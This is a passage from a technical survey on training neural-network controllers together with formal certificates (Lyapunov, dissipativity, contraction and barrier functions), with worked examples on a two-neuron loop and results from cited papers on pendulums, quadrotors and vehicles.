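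### The two-neuron loop again

The clamp in the two-neuron loop can count as one activation function, with z = −3x and u = y = clamp(z, −1, 1). With V(x) = x², the condition becomes

(1.1x + 0.1y)² − x² + λ(y − az)(z − y) < 0.

The diagonal entries of M are 0.21 − 9aλ and 0.01 − λ, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.11 − 1.5(1 + a)λ.

The clamp lies in the sector [0, 1] for all inputs, which means a = 0. The first diagonal entry is then 0.21 for every λ, so M is never negative definite and the proof fails. The sector includes y = 0, a controller that does nothing, and without control the state grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step.

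If |x| is at most r, with r at least 1/3, then |z| is at most 3r and the ratio y/z is at least 1/(3r). With this local bound, the next state lies between 0.8x and (1.1 − 0.1/r)x.

| Range of states | Sector of the clamp | Largest growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 1/3 | [1, 1] | 0.8 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | [0.667, 1] | 0.9 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.9 | [0.370, 1] | 0.989 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1 | [0.333, 1] | 1 |
| all x | [0, 1] | 1.1 |

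The choice λ = 0.1 makes M negative definite for every r below 1. At r = 0.9, the diagonal entries are −0.123 and −0.09, and the determinant is positive, as negative definiteness requires, at about 0.002. At r = 1 the determinant reaches zero. The method can therefore prove convergence on any interval smaller than the true region of attraction.

In this example, the sublevel set of V and the range in which the local bound holds are the same interval. With more state variables, they have different shapes. The sublevel sets of xᵀPx are ellipsoids, while the local bounds hold wherever the inputs to the first layer stay within chosen limits. Yin, Seiler and Arcak add matrix inequalities that keep the ellipsoid inside that region. They suggest trying a range of limits and keeping the largest ellipsoid, because narrower limits give tighter sectors but leave less room for the ellipsoid.

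Nonlinear parts of the plant can be handled the same way as neurons. In a pendulum example with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, Yin, Seiler and Arcak write the sine in the equation of motion as θ minus a remainder that lies between 0 and 0.087θ for angles up to 0.73 radians. They use a separate sector for the torque limit. The certified ellipsoid must stay within 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, of upright, because the bound on the sine fails beyond that. For time delays and unmodelled dynamics they use integral quadratic constraints, which bound sums over time instead of single steps.

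### Training the weights and the certificate together

When the weights are also unknown, the inequality contains products of the weights and P, so it is no longer linear. The usual remedy is a change of variables, illustrated here for a linear controller u = Kx. Stability requires (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P to be negative definite. This expression contains products of K and P. Substituting Q = P⁻¹ and L = KQ gives the equivalent condition that the block matrix with rows (Q, (AQ + BL)ᵀ) and (AQ + BL, Q) be positive definite. This condition is linear in Q and L, and the controller gain is then K = LQ⁻¹.

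*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) extends this change of variables to networks, after rescaling each neuron so that its sector becomes [−1, 1]. Training keeps two descriptions of the controller, the network itself and a copy used in the stability certificate. It alternates between gradient descent, which makes the network imitate an expert, and a semidefinite program, which makes the copy satisfy the stability condition and enlarges the ellipsoid. A penalty on the difference between the two descriptions brings them closer together.

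In one example, the expert steers a car by model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem. The network ran 500 steps in 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for the expert. Increasing the weight on region size fivefold enlarged the ellipsoid's volume by about a tenth, but the network copied the expert less closely. For a model aircraft, the certified region was larger than the expert's. The method covers only linear plants, and all biases in the network are zero so that its output is zero at the target.

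It also leaves a gap between the proof and the network. In a pendulum example, Yin, Seiler and colleagues stopped training when the matrices of the two descriptions still differed by 0.17 (the square root of the summed squared differences). The matrix inequality was therefore shown to hold only for the description used in the certificate, which differs slightly from the network that would run. The margin in the inequality may be large enough to cover the difference, but checking this requires solving the analysis problem again with the network's weights fixed.

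Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs*, build that step into the method. Their plant is a reaction–diffusion equation, which can describe heat spreading along a rod while a reaction produces more, and the controller acts at one end. The state is a temperature profile, which they split into infinitely many modes. The network receives only the first few, including every unstable one, but its actions disturb all the others, so the Lyapunov function has an extra term for them. They state that convergence of the training algorithm does not certify stability. They recompute the sectors and matrices for the final network and accept it only if every inequality holds. In an example with two unstable modes, the accepted network ran about a thousand times faster than the expert controller it imitated.

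### Dissipativity and gain bounds

A Lyapunov function shows that a loop settles, but not how far disturbances move it. Dissipativity can express both. Let w be the disturbance and e the performance output, meaning the signals that should stay small. The loop is dissipative if there is a storage function V, zero or positive everywhere, with

V(x_K) − V(x₀) ≤ Σ s(wₖ, eₖ), summed over the steps from 0 to K − 1,

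for every starting state, every disturbance and every K. The function s is the supply rate. If V is the energy stored in the system, the inequality means that this energy never rises by more than the amount supplied from outside.

The choice of supply rate sets the requirement. With s = 0, V can never rise, which gives stability if V is positive away from the target. With s = γ²|w|² − |e|² and a start at V = 0, the total supply cannot be negative, because V never is. It follows that

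Σ|eₖ|² ≤ γ² Σ|wₖ|².

This means that the gain from disturbance to output, also called the ℓ2-gain, is at most γ.

The gain of 5 for the two-neuron loop near zero has a short proof of this kind. There x⁺ = 0.8x + w, and the output is the state itself. With V(x) = 5x², the supply minus the change in V is

25w² − x² − [5(0.8x + w)² − 5x²] = 0.8(x − 5w)²,

which is never negative. Because a gain condition is quadratic in the state, the neuron outputs and the disturbance, it also reduces to a matrix inequality.

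### Reward training with a projection step

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, maximise a reward with dissipativity as a hard constraint. They model the plant as a continuous-time linear system connected to a block that contains all nonlinear or uncertain parts. Integral quadratic constraints describe the block's possible behaviour.

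The controller has the same structure, with neurons in place of the uncertain block. It has an internal state that acts as memory, so it can work from partial measurements, such as an angle without its rate of change. It is also an implicit network, which means that its neurons may feed one another in a loop. Ordinary feedforward networks are the special case without loops. The neurons' outputs y solve the equation y = φ(Dy + c), where φ applies the activation functions, D holds the weights between neurons, and c is the combined contribution of the memory and the measurements. Another matrix inequality, on D, ensures that this equation has exactly one solution.

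Each round of training has up to four steps:

1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights to raise the expected reward.
2. A semidefinite program searches for a storage function and multipliers λᵢ that certify the new weights. If it finds them, the round ends.
3. Otherwise, another program moves to transformed variables, in which the condition is linear in the controller and the certificate together, and finds a certified point as close as possible to the current one. Training keeps the storage function and multipliers of that point.
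4. With these held fixed, a last program finds the certified weights closest to those from step 1.

Junnarkar and colleagues prove that the linear condition obtained by the change of variables has a solution exactly when some controller with as many internal states as the plant satisfies the original condition with a quadratic storage function.

The first test is a pendulum with a reward that penalises only torque, so the reward conflicts with the stability requirement. Two unconstrained networks learned to output zero torque, and the pendulum fell. The constrained network, which had 16 neurons, stabilised the pendulum. It incurred a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee, but took longer to bring the pendulum upright.

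The second test is a cart that carries a flexible rod. The proof uses a simplified model with a rigid rod and an uncertain block of gain at most 0.1. This bound is large enough for the family of models to include the flexible rod, so training could use the detailed model while the certificate used the simple one. The certified gain from a disturbance in the motor force to the state of the rigid model was at most 0.99. The constrained network earned far more reward than the linear controller and nearly as much as the same network without the constraint. The unconstrained network did not stabilise the cart.

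Junnarkar and colleagues also tried replacing projection with a penalty for violating the condition. On the pendulum, the penalty worked about as well. On the cart, a penalty strong enough to produce certifiable controllers reduced the reward to a quarter, and weaker penalties produced controllers that failed the check.

The number of operations needed for projection grows with up to the sixth power of the combined number of plant states and neurons, so doubling both multiplies it by up to 64. Larger networks also trained less reliably. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average pendulum cost was 0.00 with 8 neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32.

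The guarantee depends on the solver's answer, which contains small rounding errors, and on the design model. The pendulum model has no torque limit, and the sector bound on its sine term holds only within 180 degrees of upright. The theorem also applies to a controller that acts continuously, so Junnarkar and colleagues note that it does not cover their simulations, which hold each signal constant for a hundredth or a thousandth of a second.

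### Networks that are stable for every weight setting

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) remove the solver from training in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*. Like the controller above, their networks combine linear memory with implicit neurons. Every network is contracting, meaning that if two copies start from different internal states a and b and receive the same inputs, the distance between their states after t steps is at most Kαᵗ|a − b|, with α below 1.

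A memory with one number shows how to build in contraction. If m⁺ = tanh(θ)m + input, the factor on m lies between −1 and 1 for every real θ, so the memory contracts whatever value gradient descent gives θ. For a full network, Revay and colleagues set the matrix in the contraction inequality equal to XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity. This sum is positive definite for any real matrix X, and they calculate the network's weights from it. According to *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), the same inequality ensures that the implicit neurons have a unique solution. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) notes that solving such inequalities during training is often intractable for large networks, which is the main reason to build them into the network.

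A contracting network does not necessarily stabilise a plant. For example, a controller that always outputs zero is contracting, but the two-neuron plant diverges under it. The Youla parameterisation, which dates from 1976, addresses this by building a family of stabilising controllers from a single one. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines it with recurrent equilibrium networks. A model predicts each measurement, and the network receives only the prediction errors, or surprises. The network's output is added to the action of a base controller that already stabilises the plant.

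The two-neuron plant without its actuator limit shows why this is safe. The plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u + w and the base controller is u = −3x. If the model is exact, the surprise after each step equals the disturbance w. Adding a correction q gives

x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.1q + w.

Because q depends only on past disturbances, not on the state or the action, it creates no new feedback path, so any stable rule for q leaves the loop stable. For example, if q is θ times the latest disturbance, the loop is stable for every θ, and training can choose θ for performance alone. The best value is −8, which removes the effect of each disturbance after one step and cuts the gain from 5 to 1.

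With the actuator limit back in place, the system is no longer stable for every θ. Let θ = 1000, and suppose a disturbance of 0.01 brings the state to 0.85. The correction is then 10, the clamp limits the total command to +1, and the next state is 1.035, which is outside the region of attraction.

Model errors also undermine the argument, because they make the surprise depend on the state and the action, which puts the network in a new feedback loop. Limiting how strongly the network can respond to its input helps. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025), which uses recurrent equilibrium networks for aircraft control, describes such limits as essential for stability when the model and the aircraft differ.

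Barbara and colleagues prove that a contracting network with a bounded response always gives a contracting loop if the plant is linear or if the controller measures the full state. If the plant is nonlinear and the measurements are partial, disturbances can destroy contraction. The loop still contracts in its response to known inputs, but its response to unknown disturbances is only bounded.

A plant that is already stable needs no base controller. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) describes controllers that contain a model of the plant and a freely chosen stable system. Training can be restricted to this form without excluding any controller that reads the full state and keeps the loop stable. For unstable plants, someone still has to supply the base controller and the model-based predictor and prove that both work.

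### Costs in controller freedom and region size

Matrix inequalities exclude many controllers that would work. Junnarkar and colleagues' projection method uses the sector [0, 1] for every neuron, which includes the case where all neurons output zero. The inequality must hold in that case too, so the linear part of the controller has to satisfy the requirement by itself, with the same storage function. The neurons can therefore only improve a linear controller that already works. The method would reject the two-neuron controller, which has no linear part, even though it stabilises its plant near zero.

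Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, criticise this line of work for its loose sector bounds, its repeated optimisation and its restriction to plants that are linear apart from sector-bounded parts. The criticism of loose bounds applies to methods that use the sector [0, 1] throughout, but less to the imitation learning method of Yin, Seiler and colleagues, which uses local sectors. Newton and Papachristodoulou propose replacing tanh with the function y = 4z/(z² + 4), which satisfies y(z² + 4) − 4z = 0 exactly. Sum-of-squares programming can use this equation directly, so the proof does not rely on an approximation of the neuron.

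The certified regions are often much smaller than the true regions of attraction. A quadratic V can certify only an ellipsoid, which may fit the true region badly, and each sector bound allows behaviour that the real neuron never shows. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) instead trains a neural storage function and checks the nonlinear equations with α,β-CROWN. On a pendulum with a torque limit, this method certified regions up to 78 times larger than a matrix inequality did.

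## Training a controller together with a proof of stability or performance

Other methods don't use the sector bounds. They train a certificate alongside the controller, either as a neural network or as a quadratic function with adjustable coefficients. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN then checks the certificate against the exact equations of the loop.

### Training on counterexamples

Counterexample-guided training concentrates on the states where the stability condition fails:

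1. Search the region for states where the current controller and Lyapunov function violate the condition, and store them.
2. Adjust the weights of both by gradient descent to reduce the total violation over the stored states.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing, then run a verifier on the whole region. If it returns a counterexample, store that state and resume training.

Suppose the gain of the two-neuron controller is still unknown, so that u = clamp(−kx, −1, 1), while V(x) = x² stays fixed. The aim is for V to fall by at least 2 per cent at each step whenever |x| ≤ 0.9. The violation at a state is then

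ReLU(V(x⁺) − 0.98V(x)).

With k = 0.5, the worst state is 0.9. It moves outward to 0.945, which gives a violation of about 0.10. A larger gain reduces the violation, so gradient descent raises k to about 1.1, where the violation is zero at every state in the interval and training stops.

A solver such as dReal can search for violations, and if it finds none, that result is the proof. A gradient search, like the one α,β-CROWN runs before attempting a proof, takes less computation. On a graphics processor it quickly produces large batches of counterexamples, but it can miss some, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

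### From two state variables to eight

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used dReal to find counterexamples for a neural Lyapunov function. Some of these counterexamples are spurious, but *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes that they do no harm here, because they only add points to the training set. The controllers were linear, and *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method ran into difficulties beyond two state variables.

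Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, trained a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. A third network replaced the plant's equations so that mixed-integer programming could represent the whole loop. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, used gradient search during training and the mixed-integer solver only for verification. They succeeded on a cart and pole, which has four state variables, but their training failed on a six-variable aircraft model once a coding error was corrected.

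Yang and colleagues rely on gradient search throughout training and run α,β-CROWN only afterwards. They also introduced the condition described above for α,β-CROWN, which excuses states where V(x) ≥ ρ. Previous methods required V to fall everywhere in a chosen box and then certified the largest sublevel set that fits inside. With the new condition, the violation at a state is

ReLU(min(ReLU(V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c·H(x⁺), ρ − V(x))),

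where H measures how far the next state lies outside the box and c is a positive weight. The expression is zero wherever the condition holds.

This change enlarges the certified region even for a simple loop. Take x⁺ = 0.9x with two state variables, V(x) = |x|² and the square from −1 to 1 in each variable. No trajectory leaves the square, so the new condition certifies all of it, whereas the old procedure certifies only the largest disc inside it, which covers 79 per cent of its area. On a quadrotor with six state variables, the old condition made training impossible because the box contained states from which V could not fall, and the gradient search always found violations there.

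However, the new condition has a trivial solution. If V(x) = px² and ρ = 1 in the two-neuron loop, the certified interval is |x| < 1/√p, and training could remove every violation by making p so large that the interval almost vanishes. Yang and colleagues therefore choose some states that the region should include and add a penalty for each one where V exceeds ρ. They take these states from a level set of the Lyapunov function for a classical linear controller. Another penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the networks less steep and easier to verify.

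V also has to be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. When the target is at zero, one of their formulas is V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁, where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. This function has both properties for any weights, so neither needs to be verified.

Most sensors don't measure the full state, so Yang and colleagues train a third component, an observer, which predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction when the actual measurements differ from the predicted ones. The closed loop then has twice as many state variables, because the estimation error of each variable counts as a state too. They proved stability for a pendulum using only angle measurements (four variables) and for a quadrotor that holds its height using a six-beam lidar (eight variables).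 These were the first neural controllers with a formal stability proof from partial measurements. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor, whose controller has only two hidden layers of eight neurons. The proofs allow for an unknown initial state but not for sensor noise.

### Training on proved bounds

Counterexample-guided training stops as soon as the violations are gone, which can leave the verifier with very little margin. With a gain of 1.101 in the example above, the condition holds at every state, but only by about 0.0001x². Interval arithmetic would need roughly 100,000 boxes to prove it for states between 0.01 and 0.9, compared with about 60 for a gain of 3.

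Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, include the verifier's calculation in the training objective. Instead of the violation at single points, they minimise a proved upper bound on the violation over a whole box. Take the box from 0.2 to 0.22 in the example. Interval arithmetic shows that the next state is at most 1.1 × 0.22 − 0.1k × 0.2 = 0.242 − 0.02k, and V(x) is at least 0.04. The violation in the box is therefore at most

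(0.242 − 0.02k)² − 0.98 × 0.04,

which falls to zero only when k reaches 2.2. Training on this bound continues well past the gain of 1.1 and ends with a controller for which the proof is easy.

For some boxes no gain is enough. In the box from 0.8 to 0.9, the actuator at its limit gives an upper bound of 0.89 on the next state, while the proof requires at most 0.792. Starting at 0.8, a box can be no wider than about 0.011. Such boxes need splitting, and Shi and colleagues do this during training. They begin with a grid of 12,000 to 58,000 boxes that together cover the region of interest. After each pass through the data, they cut every unproved box in two, along the variable that gives the two halves the lowest total loss. The full loss is

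L = average over all boxes of [ReLU(ḡ + ε) + λ·ReLU(g* + ε)] + region term.

Here ḡ is the proved bound for the box, g* is the worst violation that gradient search finds in it, ε is a small margin, and λ is 0.0001. The search term removes most real violations early, so later training can mainly tighten the bounds.

The region term prevents the collapse described above. At each step, Shi and colleagues draw random states from the whole region of interest and count how many lie in the certified set. If the share is below a chosen target, the term lowers V at the states outside the set. Unlike Yang and colleagues' penalty, the term needs no reference solution from a linear controller.

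### The boxes that training leaves unproved

At the end of training, most but not all boxes have a proof. The table gives the results for seven of the nine systems that Shi and colleagues tested. The last column counts the subdomains that α,β-CROWN visited afterwards to prove the remaining boxes.

| System | State variables | Boxes when training ended | Share already proved | Subdomains visited afterwards |
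|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 596,100 | 98.4% | 60,079 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 17,940 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 3.4 million | 99.7% | 134,187 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 19.0 million | 95.6% | 40.6 million |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 29.0 million | 95.6% | 154 million |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 20.4 million | 94.0% | 2.7 billion |

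The verifier proved every remaining box in all nine systems. The effort per box rose steeply with the number of variables, from about 9 subdomains for the cart and pole to about 120 for the six-variable quadrotor and over 2,000 for the quadrotor with lidar. The 6 per cent of boxes that remained in the largest system therefore accounted for a very large share of the work.

A box may be unproved only because its bound is loose. But proving a high percentage of the boxes is not enough for a Lyapunov proof, because all the failures can lie in the small remainder, as they do just beyond ±1 in the two-neuron loop. Shi and colleagues write that soundness is "guaranteed as long as the final verification succeeds". They add that verification can fail after training, in which case more training may help, and that it may never succeed for systems with too many state variables.

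Other training procedures stop with much weaker evidence. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains controllers for plants with varying parameters. Its first stage ends when the search finds violations at fewer than 1 per cent of the states it tries and the set of stored counterexamples has stopped growing. That is a reasonable point to start refining the candidate, but meeting these criteria doesn't bound the number of violations the search missed.

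### Verification time and region size

Certified training moves much of the work from verification to training. The next table compares the revised results that Shi and colleagues published in 2026 with those of Yang and colleagues.

| System | State variables | Yang: training + verification | Shi: training + verification | Growth of region | Shi's region as share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
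| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min + 33 s | 1.7 min + 1.8 s | 2.1× | 88% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 min + 39 s | 3.3 min + 3 s | 1.1× | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 7.3 min + 94 s | 11.8 min + 5.3 s | 2.0× | 52% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min + 1.1 h | 1.5 h + 49 s | 16× | 1% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 7.5 min + 8.9 h | 2.0 h + 0.8 h | 164× | 0.1% |

For the six-variable quadrotor, verification became 80 times faster, but total computing time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. Total time fell substantially only for the eight-variable system, from 9 hours to 2.8. Part of that reduction came from giving the verifier the boxes into which training had already split the region. When α,β-CROWN started from the undivided region instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

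The figure of 164 is a ratio of eight-dimensional volumes, equivalent to a region about 1.9 times as long in each direction. The region is still small. Its volume is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the box's is about 10⁻³, so the proof covers roughly 0.1 per cent of the states under consideration. The box isn't large either. It allows height errors up to 10 centimetres, tilts up to 36 degrees and vertical speeds up to 0.2 metres per second, and it also limits the estimation errors.

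The percentage is low partly because the Lyapunov function for this system is quadratic, which makes the proved region an ellipsoid, and an ellipsoid that just touches every face of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6 per cent of it. Shi and colleagues' region has the same volume as an ellipsoid that reaches about 72 per cent of the way to each face. A starting state picked at random from the box is still about 900 times as likely to fall outside the proved region as inside it.

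### Better samples and better certificates

The same geometry makes training harder. If nearly all random samples lie outside the region of attraction, they contain little information about where V can fall. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), by four of the five people who wrote the α,β-CROWN tutorial, addresses this with a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. It describes a Lyapunov function that stays below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. For the two-neuron loop, one such function is

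W(x₀) = 1 − exp(−0.1 Σ xₜ²),

where the sum runs over the whole trajectory from x₀. Trajectories that start closer to ±1 take longer to settle, so the sum grows. W is 0.02 at x₀ = 0.3, 0.67 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99, and it approaches 1 at the edge of the region.

Training a network to approximate such a function gives a running estimate of the region's edge. The method's first stage uses this estimate to select training states by gradient descent, and enlarges the training box as the region grows. This produces a mostly working controller and a first estimate of the region, which the second stage refines.

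The form of the certificate also matters. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) compares six kinds of function on a pendulum and a path-tracking car, each with two state variables. One kind, PLNet, applies a network G to the state and sets V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|². The construction of G limits how much it can stretch or shrink distances, so V lies between two multiples of |x|² for any weights. This prevents the sublevel sets from becoming too thin.

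Training first makes the controller imitate a linear one, then fits V to that controller, and finally adjusts both on counterexamples. A mixed-integer solver then checks that V falls throughout the box. If it does, the solver checks successive rings outside the box and stops at the first ring where the proof fails. The table shows average certified areas over five training runs.

| System | Function | Area inside the training box | Area after adding rings |
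|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132 | 821 |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 |
| Pendulum | Ordinary network | 40 | 194 |
| Path tracking | PLNet | 13.6 | 24 |
| Path tracking | Quadratic | 12.1 | 56 |
| Path tracking | Ordinary network | 9.8 | 16 |

On the pendulum, the PLNet did best by a wide margin. On path tracking, it led only slightly inside the box, and once rings were added, the plain quadratic function certified more than twice as much area as the PLNet. So a more flexible function does not reliably give a larger region, especially outside the states used in training.

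The condition and the training method can matter more than the choice of function. With the same pendulum, motor limit and training box, Shi and colleagues certified an area of 505, compared with 132 for the PLNet before the rings. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the older condition, which covers the whole box. They also exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, so their proof doesn't establish convergence to the target itself.

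*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* trains a controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball, a system with three state variables, and uses dReal to confirm the Lyapunov conditions on a fixed region. Here too, a numerical evaluation finds that V falls well beyond the certified sublevel sets, which suggests that the true region of attraction is larger.

### Learned contraction metrics

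A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one fixed target. For a drone that follows a changing path, the whole loop of drone and controller should be contracting, like the recurrent equilibrium networks above, which means that any two of its trajectories converge. If the desired path is a trajectory of the loop, every other trajectory then converges to it.

Whether a loop contracts can depend on how one measures distance. In the two-neuron loop, the states 0.5 and 0.6 move to 0.45 and 0.56, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.11. If each short stretch of the line near x is instead given a length of 1/(1 − |x|)² times its ordinary length, the distance between the two states falls from 0.50 to 0.45. With this weighting, distances shrink by at least 9 per cent per step throughout the region of attraction. With several state variables, the weighting becomes a positive definite matrix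 M(x), called a metric, which is usually hard to find by hand.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a metric and a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables. If J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the closed loop and Ṁ is the rate of change of M along a trajectory, the condition for contraction at rate c is

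MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ≤ 0,

meaning that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. They compute an interval for each matrix entry over a region of states, then prove the condition for every matrix within those intervals. A 10-by-10 matrix of intervals has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of extreme values, but a theorem from 1994 reduces the check to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

They also rearrange the condition before bounding it, because interval methods lose accuracy when the same quantity appears several times. In a one-variable example, rearranging lowers the upper bound from 1.5, which is too high to prove contraction, to 0, which is low enough.

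The training loss is a proved bound over the whole region, so a loss of zero completes the proof without a separate verifier. Harapanahalli and colleagues start with a small region and enlarge it each time the loss reaches zero. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The final region includes positions within 10 metres of the origin in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees.

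This region is far larger than the one for the eight-variable quadrotor, but the guarantee is weaker. It applies only while the drone stays in the region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues don't prove that it will. Some simulated trajectories left the region, though the controller brought them back. The method also doesn't enforce limits on the control inputs, and the researchers leave both problems to future work.

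### Guarantees under disturbances

Disturbances add variables to both the proof and the search for counterexamples. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) handles disturbances whose maximum size depends on the state. It combines networks that have a built-in limit on how steeply their outputs can change with a branch-and-bound verifier that uses this limit.

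Junnarkar and colleagues (2026) prove a gain bound by training a storage function on counterexamples. They test the method on a pendulum with two state variables, using a controller that has two more as memory. The motor is barely strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal, and the disturbance is a torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. The gain from disturbance to state must be at most 100. They compare four ways to certify this bound by the area of pendulum angles and speeds each one covers.

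| Method | Certified area | Compared with matrix inequality | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 1× | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN with the same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 51× | 9 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN after training the storage function | 10.8 | 68× | 36 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN after training both | 12.5 | 78× | 32 minutes |

Most of the 78-fold increase therefore came from checking the nonlinear equations directly instead of using sector bounds. Training contributed a further factor of only 1.5. In a second test, the proof had to cover every difference of up to 25 per cent between the actual and commanded torque. The trained region was 10 times larger than the one from the matrix inequality, and verification alone took 96 minutes.

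Two details weaken these proofs. The verifier skips a small neighbourhood where the state and disturbance are both close to zero. A gain bound adds up contributions from every step, so a trajectory that enters this neighbourhood includes unchecked steps. Junnarkar and colleagues also shrink the box for each check by sampling the sublevel set, finding the extremes of the samples and adding a small margin. If part of the set extends beyond this margin, the verifier does not check that part.

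All the systems above have at most ten state variables. For a large group of similar machines, one way around this limit is to split the certificate. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle in a line its own function Vᵢ and require

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum runs over vehicle i and its neighbours, the weights γᵢⱼ for each vehicle add up to less than 1, dᵢ is the disturbance on that vehicle and ψ limits its effect. If every vehicle satisfies its inequality, disturbances don't grow as they pass along the line. Each check involves only one vehicle and its neighbours, so adding vehicles increases the number of checks but not the number of variables in any of them.

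## Learning barrier functions and probabilistic safety certificates

A system proven to be stable can still pass through unsafe states on its way to the target. To rule this out, several research groups train a barrier function along with the controller and then verify the result.

### A controller and a barrier trained together

Hengjun Zhao and colleagues do this for continuous-time plants in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*. With h positive on the safe side, their barrier function has to meet three conditions:

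1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state.
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever h(x) = 0, the motion of the closed loop makes h increase.

A trajectory from a permitted initial state to an unsafe state would have to cross h = 0 from positive to negative, and the third condition makes that impossible.

Training requires no simulation. Zhao and colleagues place a grid of states over the region and penalise each state that violates a condition. Almost no grid point lies exactly on the boundary, so they apply the third penalty in a narrow band around it. When the total penalty reaches zero, the SMT solver iSAT3 searches the whole region for violations.

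In one example, a car follows a straight path at constant speed. It starts within 1 unit of the path and must stay within 5. The first pair of networks had zero penalty at the grid points but failed verification. It passed after further training that required h to increase at a rate of at least 0.01 in the band, a margin that allows for the solver's approximation errors.

Such a margin can be too weak where the plant moves fast, because h may increase quickly there even when the motion is almost parallel to the boundary. A small error in the computed gradient of h would then reverse the sign of its computed rate of change. For the two systems with three state variables, Zhao and colleagues therefore also penalised shallow angles between the motion and the boundary.

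| System | State variables | Average training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a path | 2 | 26 s | 8 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 15 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 2 | 219 s | 5 s |
| Bicycle | 3 | 13 min | 22 min |
| Artificial test system | 3 | 15 min | 101 min |

Every controller has five hidden neurons and every barrier has ten, so larger networks do not explain the jump in verification time.

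### Safe controllers that miss the target

Barrier conditions don't require progress toward the target. In simulation, the verified controller kept the car within its limits but left it far from the path. In the extreme case of the two-neuron loop with a gain of 1 instead of 3, the next state is 1.1x − 0.1x = x for every |x| up to 1. The function h(x) = 0.9 − |x| is then a valid barrier, although the state never moves.

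Zhao and colleagues first raised the margin on the unsafe states, which brought the car closer to the path, but it still settled more than 0.5 units away. They then added a penalty that makes the loop nearly stop at the target and keep moving at all sampled states more than a small distance from it. With this penalty, the simulated car converged to the path. But a loop that circles the target forever would also avoid the penalty, and iSAT3 checks only the barrier conditions, so simulation is still the only evidence of convergence.

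Third, they clamped the controller's output to the actuator's limits. With some tuning of the stability penalty, the networks performed about as well as a classical linear controller.

### Barriers under actuator limits

A control barrier function h requires only that some allowed action keeps the state safe. In continuous time, the condition at every state with h(x) ≥ 0 is

max over allowed u of ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x),

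where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. For many plants, ḣ is a linear function of the action. The maximum then lies at a corner of the box of allowed actions, so a verifier needs to consider only the corners.

Actuator limits determine how large the safe set can be. Suppose the unsafe states of the two-neuron plant begin at |x| = 1.2. States with |x| between 1 and 1.2 are not unsafe, but no allowed action can stop the plant from eventually passing 1.2. Therefore, r − |x| is a discrete-time control barrier function only for r up to 1. Without the actuator limit, r could be almost 1.2.

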